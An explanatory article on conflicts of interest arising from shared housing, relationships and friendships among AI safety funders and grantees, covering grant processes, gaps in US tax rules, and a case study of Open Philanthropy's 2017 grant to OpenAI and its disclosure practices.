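# Conflicts of interest from shared housing and relationships in AI safety funding

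## How AI safety is funded and why funders and grantees know each other

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research, policy work and the training of new researchers, and philanthropy largely funds the work done outside AI companies. Grantmakers and grantees form a small community, concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Some of them are close friends, housemates, partners or spouses. When one of them has a say over another's grant, the funder has to decide who should know about the relationship and whether someone else should decide on the grant.

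### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a person's private ties or gains could sway an official decision, whether or not they do. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The public summary of its policy defined the term similarly, as an actual or perceived conflict between someone's private interests and their official responsibilities. Its staff also had to watch for potential conflicts.

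For example, a programme officer at a foundation might be dating a researcher. The conflict is only potential while the researcher lives on a university salary and asks for no grant. It becomes actual when the officer has to assess the researcher's proposal. If a colleague takes over the proposal and the officer has no part in the decision, a reasonable outsider who knows about the couple might still suspect a favour. This is a perceived conflict, and it does damage even where the judgement was sound, because a rejected applicant who knows about the relationship can't see how the decision was made.

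Open Philanthropy also separated one-off conflicts from lasting ones. A one-off conflict involves a single transaction, such as a grantee paying for a staff member's trip to an event or the office buying holiday gifts from a company that a colleague's spouse owns, and declining the offer ends it. A staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, or who investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner, has a conflict that recurs at every renewal for as long as the relationship lasts. Nearly all conflicts from personal ties, meaning family, romance, shared housing and close friendship, are lasting. These ties also change in ways that shareholdings don't, as when friends start dating or couples split up, so a complete list of them can be out of date within months.

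### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, uses a somewhat different set of public grants and puts Coefficient's 2025 total at about $400 million. It puts the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million.

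The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant programme backed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, most of them for work on AI. Twelve recommenders took part, three of them anonymously. Each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and revised those estimates after talking with the others. Tallinn stated how much he valued deferring to each recommender. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could adjust the result. A few enthusiastic recommenders can secure a grant for an applicant without majority support. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got $754,000 on the recommendation of one panel of six and nothing from the two other panels. That looks like an ordinary difference of opinion, but high estimates from an applicant's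 friend would affect the result in the same way.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has been far smaller, and many of its grants went to individuals, for whom a grant can be a year's income. EA Funds, the group of charitable funds it belongs to, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $42,000 each on average. The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

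The closure shows how few people allocate the money. Much of the $2.8 million will go through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager, started in 2026. Habryka and other LTFF managers will help allocate it there. Lightcone waived its usual fees of 3% and 2% on the transfer to avoid the perception of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the larger issue was bias in where the money goes. The commenter expected many recipients in such a small field to be friends and former colleagues of the people allocating the funds, and thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if people acknowledged it.

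### Where a tie can enter a grant

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides a typical grant into five stages. The process starts when a grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposed grant and recommends for or against it, finds a promising person or group. The investigator has a first conversation with them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Staff find most grantees this way and only occasionally open a call for proposals, though smaller funders depend on applications.

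The first advantage a friend can have is hearing that money is available, or coming to mind when an investigator wonders who might run a project. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an early account of Open Philanthropy's methods, Helen Toner wrote that programme officers often heard about opportunities from other people in the field. A funder that works this way will look for staff with many contacts when it hires.

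The investigation comes next, and usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Toner described one kind of grant that Open Philanthropy found especially attractive, in which a person or group seemed unusually able, shared its values, and had a reasonable idea but too little money. If the person was strong enough, the funder would not worry much about the idea. There is a good case for betting on people in a young field with few track records, but affection is especially likely to bias judgements of someone's ability and values. An investigator who has lived with an applicant for three years knows things that no reference letter contains, but is badly placed to judge which of them matter.

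In *Projects, People and Processes*, Holden Karnofsky (2017) of Open Philanthropy compared funders who judge each project themselves, funders who defer to trusted staff, and funders who rely on fixed criteria and panels of reviewers, as the US National Institutes of Health do. Karnofsky, who at the time approved Open Philanthropy's grants together with Tuna, preferred to defer to trusted people because they know the most and can back unusual ideas. He conceded that deference can lead to decisions based on relationships rather than merit. He thought panels reduce that risk but are slow and rigid, and that applicants learn to game them. Open Philanthropy therefore accepted some risk of favouritism so that it could move faster and fund bolder ideas.

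Approval is the main check on a grant, and it has become weaker. The investigator writes up the case and approvers question it. As of 2026, a typical Coefficient grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation, so that he could set up an institute. Certain senior staff can also recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval. None of this is improper, and faster approval helps grantees, who hate waiting. But an approver sees the applicant largely through the investigator's write-up, and cannot take into account a personal tie that nobody has mentioned.

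Refusals are harder to examine than grants because a grants database lists only what a funder paid for. It omits researchers whom no grant investigator thought to call and groups that ran out of savings while waiting for a decision. Personal ties can also work against people. An investigator may be cold towards a former partner, or turn down a deserving friend to avoid gossip.

After choosing a grant, Coefficient generally recommends it to a legal donor, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does legal due diligence and makes the formal decision. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient has conditionally approved have been funded, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request. If the legal donors were reassessing each grant's merit, they would refuse more of them. Tallinn is more actively involved in SFF, since he decides how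 much to trust each recommender.

The last stage is renewal. Coefficient does not require written reports by default, but the investigator usually checks in by call or form, often every six months. A renewal review can be quicker and simpler than the original one, and the sums can be much larger. Coefficient staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Epoch grant is more than double the support of the previous four years. By the time of a renewal, the investigator and the grantee may have formed a tie that did not exist at the first grant, because they have spent years working together.

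### Why everyone knows everyone

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eleven funders with roughly 110 full-time positions, about 70 of them at Coefficient. Its numbers are often best guesses, but they suggest how few people work at these funders. A 2026 Coefficient recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new hire would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million, paying for dozens or hundreds of people to work full-time. Anyone in that job soon has professional ties to a large part of the field.

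Recruitment further narrows the group of people who make grants. In the comments on that post, a Coefficient grantmaker named four colleagues Coefficient had hired early in their careers, and a reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Another commenter, who has sometimes been an SFF recommender, said that SFF recruits temporary grantmakers who have been in the community for a while. It is sensible to ask for experience in the field, but grantmakers who have it have probably met the applicants.

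Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives the fullest journalistic account of the overlap between funders and grantees. Transformer is a publication about AI, and the article discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings in a few cities, including Berkeley and San Francisco. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, or to the rationalists, a community that grew up around online writing on reasoning and AI risk. Transformer reports that researchers in these circles sometimes live with, date and socialise online with only each other. Group houses, which several unrelated adults share, are common among Bay Area members of both movements, so a housemate may also be a colleague, an applicant or a reviewer.

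People also move between the institutions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has a founder and several researchers from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient and Longview. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when Transformer published its article. Transformer reported that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient, so their household had links to a funder, a lab, an evaluator and a government office. Transformer alleged no misconduct, and its sources generally thought that people handled such tensions in good faith, but it concluded that these tensions create at least the appearance of conflicts of interest.

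The article compares these relationships with those at universities, where academics so often pair up that the difficulty of finding two faculty jobs in one place is called the "two-body problem". The comparison is partly fair, since specialists in both settings work long hours together and some fall in love. But the two-body problem is about couples looking for work, not about who awards grants. Even if a physicist's spouse works in the next office, the physicist's grant application goes to a public agency and a panel of reviewers, in a field with thousands of possible reviewers. In AI safety, the spouse may work for the main funder, and a replacement reviewer may also be a friend of the applicant.

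Familiarity has benefits. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that someone he already knows is far easier to take on, because a stranger needs vetting. Skipping that step saves a funder in a hurry weeks, but it disadvantages the stranger, who may be better. Transformer is even more concerned about shared ideas. It cites Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who complained that the enthusiasm for one line of research reflects the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. That would be groupthink, which could happen even among people who had never lived together or been in a relationship.

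### What US tax law catches

Two federal tax rules deal with insiders who profit from charitable money. Section 4941 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes "self-dealing" between a private foundation and a "disqualified person", which includes the foundation's managers, its major donors and their families. Section 4958 taxes "excess benefits" that insiders take from public charities and some other exempt organisations. Both rules use a list to define which relatives count as family, and the lists differ.

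For private foundations, *Internal Revenue Code § 4946* defines a person's family as only their spouse, ancestors, children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and the spouses of those descendants. The IRS's *Member of the family* page confirms that the omission of brothers and sisters is deliberate. *Internal Revenue Code Section 4958. Taxes on excess benefit transactions* uses the same list but adds brothers and sisters, including half-siblings, and their spouses. Neither list mentions unmarried partners. The Treasury's definition of a spouse, in the Federal Register (2016), requires a lawful marriage and excludes registered domestic partnerships and civil unions.

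| Relation to the decision-maker | Family under sections 4941 and 4946 | Family under section 4958 |
|---|---|---|
| Husband or wife | Yes | Yes |
| Child, or child's spouse | Yes | Yes |
| Brother or sister, or their spouse | No | Yes |
| Spouse's brother or sister | No | No |
| Fiancé or fiancée | No | No |
| Unmarried partner, including a registered domestic partner | No | No |
| Housemate or close friend | No | No |

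If a trustee of a private foundation approves $100,000 for an independent researcher who is the trustee's husband, the grant is self-dealing, however good the research. The IRS's *Private foundations* guidance explains that Congress wanted to prevent such deals entirely rather than require fair terms. The family rule does not cover a fiancé, a live-in partner of ten years or a housemate, though it would apply if the fiancé's grant were renewed after the wedding. A grant to a housemate could still be self-dealing if the housemate used it to pay rent to the trustee, because foundation money might then be benefiting the trustee directly.

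If the same person sits on the board of a public charity, the rules cover more relatives. The federal regulation, the eCFR's *§ 53.4958-3 Definition of disqualified person*, counts any voting board member as an insider. A payment to the board member's sister now comes within the rules, but the tax applies only to the part that exceeds the value of what the charity gets in return. The rules still don't cover the fiancé, the partner or the housemate.

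Both regimes have further gaps that matter in AI safety. Most of the money goes to organisations, and under IRS guidance a foundation's grant to a public charity is not self-dealing merely because an officer or director of the charity also manages the foundation. In one ruling, a foundation could support a hospital even though two people were trustees of both. The case for self-dealing would seem even weaker if a spouse were simply on the grantee's ordinary payroll, unless the foundation meant the grant for that spouse.

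The person with the most influence over a grant may not count as an insider either. Section 4946 includes foundation employees with authority over the act in question, but Coefficient's investigators mostly work for a separate company that recommends grants to the foundation. In the regulation's examples for public charities, a law school dean is an insider because the dean manages a school that brings in a substantial part of the university's income, while the chair of a small department that doesn't is not an insider. Someone who runs a modest grant fund inside a large charity seems closer to the department chair.

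Much of Coefficient's money comes from donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. Section 4958, which CustomsMobile reproduces, has a stricter rule for these funds. It treats the full amount of a grant to the donor, to an adviser the donor appointed, or to a relative of either as an excess benefit. The rule uses the same list of relatives, so it doesn't cover partners or housemates either. When a donor such as Tallinn gives his own money directly, neither set of rules governs his choice of recipient.

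The publicly known ties in Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI were a shared house and an engagement, which neither list includes. The rules for relationships like these are mostly ones that each funder writes for itself.

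## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. He lived with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

Nobody disputes these ties, because Open Philanthropy disclosed them. Critics charge that Open Philanthropy handled the ties badly and that the ties changed its decision. These charges need separate evidence, because a funder can mishandle a conflict of interest and still make a good grant, or follow a careful procedure while the people involved deceive themselves.

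### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) described a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but its case for the grant depended on the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), close study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

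Open Philanthropy focused mainly on the possibility that AI would transform the world within 20 years. If that happened, it expected a leading developer to have far more influence over events than any group working only on reducing the risks. It looked for industry organisations that were explicitly trying to build such AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, seemed to fit best.

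At a public event that June, someone asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI might do harm. He called the grant a "big risky swing", according to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017). He said Open Philanthropy knew how to fund academics but had no idea how to influence industry, because it could not make a grant to Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams. OpenAI was a nonprofit, which made it close to the only important enough laboratory that could accept a grant. Two weeks earlier, according to Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell NYC Research Event May 22, 2017* (2017), Karnofsky had told a New York audience that he was spending time at OpenAI to change its culture, so that its researchers would find safety as interesting and prestigious as the work they already did.

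The grant was far larger than Open Philanthropy's earlier grants for AI safety. The blogger Ben Hoffman pointed out in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that it exceeded the combined recent grants to four of the field's main organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hoffman (2017) also wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Some online critics complained that MIRI had received only about $500,000, a sixtieth as much.

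The grant was also large compared with Open Philanthropy's other spending. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a little over $100 million in grants, excluding those to charities recommended by GiveWell, its parent organisation. A recent grant for genetically modifying mosquitoes to stop malaria, which Karnofsky cited in New York as a major one, was about $20 million.

Open Philanthropy expected the grant's size to surprise readers and gave several reasons for it. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It found the distant future so hard to predict that it preferred a close relationship with an important laboratory to any particular line of research. It disliked supplying too much of any one organisation's budget, but was less worried about this with OpenAI, which had other donors. It thought explaining its full reasoning would be "prohibitively difficult".

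### The disclosure

Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties in two sentences near the bottom of the page, under the heading "Relationship disclosures". It said that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano "are both technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and ...", and that Karnofsky "is engaged to Dario's sister Daniela".

The advisory roles were professional ties, but they meant that Open Philanthropy asked two of the grantee's employees for technical judgements. Karnofsky also lived with both men, and his engagement to Daniela Amodei made Dario Amodei his future brother-in-law. Daniela did not yet work at OpenAI, so the grant would not pay her salary at that point.

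Open Philanthropy's disclosure is frank, as few foundations would publicly say who lives with their director, but it is easy to miss. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, posted a shorter notice that repeated the case for the partnership and left out the ties.

Much earlier on its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy had counted personal contact in the grant's favour. It expected good communication with OpenAI because both organisations were in San Francisco and "some informal relationships already exist" between their staff. It did not mention there that these relationships included its director's household, and a reader who stopped at that point would probably have assumed they were professional acquaintances. The expectation was reasonable, since researchers will tell a friend things they would not tell a visiting funder, and a director whom the staff already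 trust can do more than a stranger. But the relationships also gave outsiders a reason to doubt the people who cited them in support of the grant.

### Who took part in the decision

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal that included general support and a board seat. Its staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked with OpenAI's leaders, and consulted their own technical advisors and several other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page about the grant before publication. Such a review protects confidential information but also gives a grantee a chance to soften the account.

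The page does not name the grant investigator, who reviewed the text but did not write it. The investigator presumably worked under Karnofsky, the executive director. An investigator with doubts about OpenAI would have had to tell him that his housemates' employer was a poor choice for a grant and that he should not join its board.

Karnofsky and Tuna normally approved grants together, but in this case Karnofsky had the ties and was going to take the board seat. Open Philanthropy's published account does not say whether he recused himself or, if he did, whether Tuna decided alone or someone else took his place. He may have recused himself without anyone recording it.

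Internal disclosure does not seem to have been the problem. The organisation's own website mentioned the engagement, and the donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, knew the couple. Moskovitz later thanked Daniela Amodei for "luring" Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with them.

The role of the technical advisors is harder to defend. Open Philanthropy said that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its advisors' views. It had other advisors besides Amodei and Christiano, and it did not say whose views it meant or whether anyone had assessed their own employer. In June, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy could judge whether the field was improving by asking its technical advisors, "the people we trust most", how good the researchers and their work were. As an example of safety work at OpenAI, he mentioned a new paper in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip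 by repeatedly choosing the better of two video clips. He said that its main authors were Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. Open Philanthropy was thus relying for its view of the field on people who had written some of the work that counted in OpenAI's favour.

In 2017 few people understood both modern machine learning and the long-term worries about it, so a funder that excluded everyone with a stake would have had less informed advice. According to its June transcript, Open Philanthropy also discussed the pros and cons at length with FHI and MIRI, which Karnofsky counted among the groups most concerned about the dangers. That was a real check, though he did not report what they advised. Both had also received money from Open Philanthropy, which may have made them more tactful.

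Choosing who would sit on the board was a separate decision with the same conflict. Karnofsky was to oversee OpenAI's safety work, and two of the people doing that work were his housemates. This created a conflict on OpenAI's side as well, since a director may be slow to criticise the work of people he lives with. A reader asked on Open Philanthropy's blog about other candidates for the seat. The respondent, evidently Karnofsky because the reply refers to "my goals for this partnership", wrote that staff had considered someone from outside Open Philanthropy, but he declined to explain the final choice.

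A recusal statement can be short. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, while he was also advising the US government on AI standards. The foundation's announcement included one sentence saying that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. Even readers who disagree with that arrangement know what it is. On the evidence Open Philanthropy published in 2017, the charge of bad handling is fair only in the limited sense that it disclosed the ties but not what it had done about them.

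### Hoffman's argument and the replies

In April 2017, Hoffman wrote three posts criticizing the grant. He also had a personal tie to Christiano, whom he described as a former housemate and one of the most careful and insightful thinkers on AI safety he knew.

Hoffman began from the premise that OpenAI, as its founders conceived it, made the world more dangerous. If its research was leading towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it gave DeepMind a close competitor. Each laboratory might then rush and skip safety checks for fear that the other would get there first, and OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would help more competitors catch up. If its research was not leading there, Hoffman thought OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from the groups working on the real problem.

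Christiano replied in the comments, speaking for himself. He accepted that more groups are generally harder to coordinate, but thought that one more sufficiently well-intentioned group was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to harm it. He expected OpenAI's openness to have little effect on safety. Other readers objected that Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory were already competing, so DeepMind had never led the field without competitors. In June, Karnofsky replied that people were wrong to imagine a race between safety research and research that makes AI more powerful. He doubted that ten years of advance safety work would be worth much, because the problems would become easier to study as powerful AI came closer. He thought it mattered more to have a community of people used to thinking about these problems, some of them inside the leading laboratories.

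Hoffman's next premise was that OpenAI did not need the money. Its backers had pledged $1 billion and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, and Open Philanthropy was adding 3% to that sum. He reasoned that OpenAI must have been getting something else for its board seat, most obviously the approval of a respected funder. He considered the seat "very expensive" for Open Philanthropy because it was paying so little in dollars. He worried less about people who already followed the field than about newcomers a year later, who would see Open Philanthropy's name attached to OpenAI and take it for an endorsement.

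Several commenters replied that a pledge is not cash. One used an estimate that OpenAI cost about $9 million a year to run, in which case $30 million would pay for three more years. Others suggested that OpenAI would have given Karnofsky a seat for free but charged for it so that it could refuse other groups, or that the grant was a trial that might lead to more funding. Hoffman answered that either the grant was big enough to expand OpenAI, which was bad if OpenAI increased the danger, or it was too small to matter and OpenAI was gaining an endorsement. His argument depends on the premise that OpenAI increased the danger. If Karnofsky could make OpenAI safer, both a larger OpenAI and a public endorsement might be acceptable.

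Hoffman's remaining premise was about judgement. A funder that buys a board seat claims to know better than the people it funds, and Hoffman's *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017) argued that Open Philanthropy had no record of results to support that claim. He noted that Open Philanthropy itself had warned, in a footnote on the grant page, against making organisations too dependent on its money and guidance. He asked why, if he was wrong about Karnofsky's judgement, Open Philanthropy should not also buy seats for better-known thinkers on AI risk, such as Nick Bostrom or Stuart Russell. Karnofsky accepted part of this criticism, telling the June audience that Open Philanthropy had not yet evaluated its past impact as much as it needed to, partly because 2016 was its first year of large-scale giving.

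Hoffman found it worrying that Open Philanthropy's largest grant had gone to an organisation where Karnofsky's "housemate and future brother-in-law" was a leading researcher, but he wrote that nepotism was "not my central objection". People with shared values naturally become close, he wrote, and he would have ignored the tie if the grant had been obviously good. It bothered him because he could not find a compelling case for the grant. In effect, he treated the tie as a rival explanation for the grant, which becomes more plausible as the official explanation gets weaker. A reader persuaded by Open Philanthropy's case for working inside industry has much less reason to look for another explanation.

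Sarah Constantin was blunter in a comment on the first post: "From the outside, this looks like nepotism." Open Philanthropy had been advising its donors to spend slowly, and then made its largest grant to the employer of two of Karnofsky's long-time friends. It had published no survey of the other organisations and researchers it might have funded. Constantin did not object to finding candidates through friendship, which she compared to getting a friend a job interview. But she thought the friend should then have to pass the same impersonal test as everyone else, and there seemed to be no such test for this grant.

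A commenter who disclosed a friendship with Dario Amodei replied that the other leading laboratories were companies or government bodies and could not accept donations, and that Open Philanthropy's grants were never meant as prizes in a fair competition. This is a good explanation of why Google Brain got nothing, but it does less to explain how Open Philanthropy concluded that influence at a laboratory was worth more than anything else it could buy for $30 million. The commenter also admitted to knowing things through Amodei that could not be shared, and to having adopted his opinions on AI risk wholesale. Hoffman agreed that the ties alone proved little, since the much smaller grant to MIRI had involved just as many conflicts of interest.

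### What happened to the ties

The disclosure described the ties as of March 2017, and they soon became closer. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married. She joined OpenAI in 2018 and rose to vice president of safety and policy, an area the grant had asked Karnofsky to oversee. Her brother became vice president of research.

Years later, a commenter on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, called these appointments very problematic. The commenter argued that they came with salaries and probably helped the siblings raise money for Anthropic, the rival company they left to found. Another writer compared OpenAI to companies that seem to win over regulators by hiring their relatives. Someone replied that the influence could have gone both ways, since a funder that wants a laboratory to take safety seriously may be pleased when it promotes safety-minded employees.

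None of them offered evidence that Karnofsky had a part in either appointment, or that OpenAI made them to please him. Dario Amodei was already a leading researcher there in 2017, so his promotion needs no special explanation. Daniela Amodei took her job the year after the grant, so it could have been an inducement only if somebody was already planning it. But the grant page disclosed Karnofsky's engagement to her when she had no job at OpenAI, and she took one within about a year.

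Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year, and some observers have guessed that he recommended her. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who returned within days. Critics of the grant take this as proof that the grant bought little power. Karnofsky had given up his seat two years earlier, so this is a harsh way to judge the grant, but it does suggest that a director's formal powers gave less control than Open Philanthropy may have hoped.

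Little is public about what Karnofsky did on OpenAI's board. When someone asked on the EA Forum, Moskovitz replied that he was unsure what he could share for legal reasons, and that any one director's impact is hard to establish. He did say in general terms that Karnofsky had pressed safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them.

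Christiano might have been a useful witness, since he led alignment research at OpenAI for most of Karnofsky's time on the board. But when he left in 2021, he signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He had not discussed the agreement publicly until readers asked about it in the comments on his *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on participants' accounts to judge the partnership, which was the main reason for the grant.

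### Whether OpenAI needed the money

The forum argument then turned to what would have happened without the grant. Moskovitz thought many critics imagined Open Philanthropy had helped bring OpenAI into existence. After going back to messages from around 2016 and talking with Karnofsky, he gave "effectively 0%" probability to OpenAI failing to start without the grant. He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. Alternatively, the first donors might have given more.

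He also rejected the idea that OpenAI had sold the seat under pressure. He wrote that young companies usually give board seats to major investors, and that Altman had welcomed Open Philanthropy joining but did not mind if it preferred not to. This fits Hoffman's suspicion that OpenAI was not mainly after the money, but it does not show that OpenAI wanted an endorsement, because Altman may just have wanted Karnofsky's advice.

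A commenter answered that few serious critics believed OpenAI would not have existed without the grant. Rather, the commenter said, they worried that it would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors, and that AI progress would have been slower as a result. Another commenter offered a simple model in which each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a very large investment. With no other money, $30 million pays for 30 experiments and gives about a 26% chance of at least one such model. If the laboratory can already afford 100 experiments, the extra 30 raise its chance from about 63% to 73%. If it can already afford 1,000, they make almost no difference. The importance of the grant therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could actually have drawn on, which cannot be determined from the $1 billion in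 pledges.

Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had been on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, where investors kept investing because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress. OpenAI could have replaced the $30 million without a spectacular success, since it only had to raise that amount from somebody, at any valuation, and could have turned to its founding donors. He hoped Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI progress and doubted it had sped it up.

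His account is plausible, and he was in a better position than his critics to know. But it relies on messages he did not publish and on a conversation with Karnofsky, who made the decision in question. Even if his account is right, the grant could have had some effect. If it postponed OpenAI's search for commercial investors, it gave a leading laboratory more time to work without them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky defended the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, but accepted that faster progress in AI is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

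### Whether the ties changed the decision

A bad outcome would not show that friendship caused the grant, since funders without friends at OpenAI also gave it money. The critics had no direct evidence that Karnofsky's ties swayed him. They pointed to the grant's unusual size, the lack of a published comparison with other uses of the money, and the advice from OpenAI's own employees.

Several facts also count against reading the grant as a favour. OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy first. Open Philanthropy had a general reason for wanting influence in industry, and almost nowhere else to buy it. It openly favoured "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts that nine bets in ten may fail if the tenth is a great success, so a large, risky grant fitted its usual approach. It also disclosed the engagement on its website, which people trying to hide a favour don't usually do.

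Personal ties are more likely to change what a funder believes than to cause deliberate favouritism. Karnofsky told the June audience that the people who started OpenAI had "genuinely really good intentions", and that OpenAI wanted to do the most it could for safety. Two of his housemates knew the laboratory from the inside, which is better evidence than most funders get. But employees can be wrong about their employer, and it is hard to discount the opinions of people one likes and lives with. Either good information or misplaced trust could have led to the same grant and the same page explaining it.

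The EA Forum commenter who criticised the promotions made a similar point. The commenter was confident that Karnofsky had sincerely judged the grant to be beneficial, but did not think anyone's judgement could withstand such a severe conflict of interest when the arguments were so finely balanced. Another participant admitted that the grant would have looked highly suspicious to someone with less trust in Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy. Outsiders had no record of who made the decision, so they had to rely largely on their opinion of Karnofsky.

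If the ties affected the grant, they probably affected its terms more than the choice of laboratory. Any funder with Open Philanthropy's strategy would have considered OpenAI, because so few laboratories met its criteria and could take a donation. The amount, the lack of spending restrictions, and the choice of Karnofsky for the board depended much more on judgement, and a colleague with no friends at OpenAI might have bargained harder or chosen differently on each of them.

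Outsiders can debate the grant in this much detail only because Open Philanthropy published two sentences about its director's home life. Five months later, in August 2017, it stopped routinely publishing such disclosures.

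## What funders disclose about personal ties

Disclosure lets people who did not know about a personal tie act on it. How much they can do depends on their powers and on when they learn of it. If a grant investigator tells an approver at the start that the applicant is a housemate, the approver can question the recommendation more closely, ask a colleague to investigate instead, or turn the grant down. A member of the public who reads the same fact on a website after the grant is paid can only complain or trust the funder less. Another donor considering the same applicant can give the funder's enthusiasm less weight.

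A disclosure can also be too vague to show how close a tie is. A note that the investigator "knows" the applicant could describe a couple, or two people who once spoke on the same conference panel. Anyone told about the tie still has to judge how much it affected the recommendation.

Open Philanthropy used to tell both its approvers and the public. From August 2017 it generally told only its approvers.

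### What Open Philanthropy used to publish

On 12 August 2017, while the disclosures were still online, a GitHub user, riceissa (2017), posted a table of 202 Open Philanthropy grants, marking those with a published relationship disclosure. About one in eight (26) had one. Six of the 11 grants labelled "AI risk" had a disclosure, compared with 20 of the other 191. Those six grants accounted for about $36 million of the $44 million in that category, mostly because of the OpenAI grant.

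The table records only whether a disclosure existed, not how strong the tie was. A disclosure could cover a professional tie, such as an advisory role, as well as a friendship. Some of the unmarked grants may have involved ties that nobody thought worth reporting. Still, the disclosure rate for AI was about five times as high as for everything else, and outsiders can no longer check whether that has changed.

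Another table by riceissa (2017), from the day before, shows the downside of publication for staff. It used 88 disclosure entries to rank named staff and advisers by the total value of the grants in which they had a disclosed tie. The $500,000 grant to MIRI alone had entries for six named people. The first version listed one person at $96 million because it counted a $30 million grant three times, and the corrected figure was $33 million. Anyone looking for favouritism would want a list like this, but the people named in it might understandably object.

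### Why it stopped

Open Philanthropy had started publishing less a year earlier. According to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, it wrote up most grants in depth until September 2016. That month, in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that it would no longer do this for every grant. He thought GiveWell should explain nearly everything because it asks the public to follow its recommendations, whereas Open Philanthropy's job was to give money away well and share what it learned.

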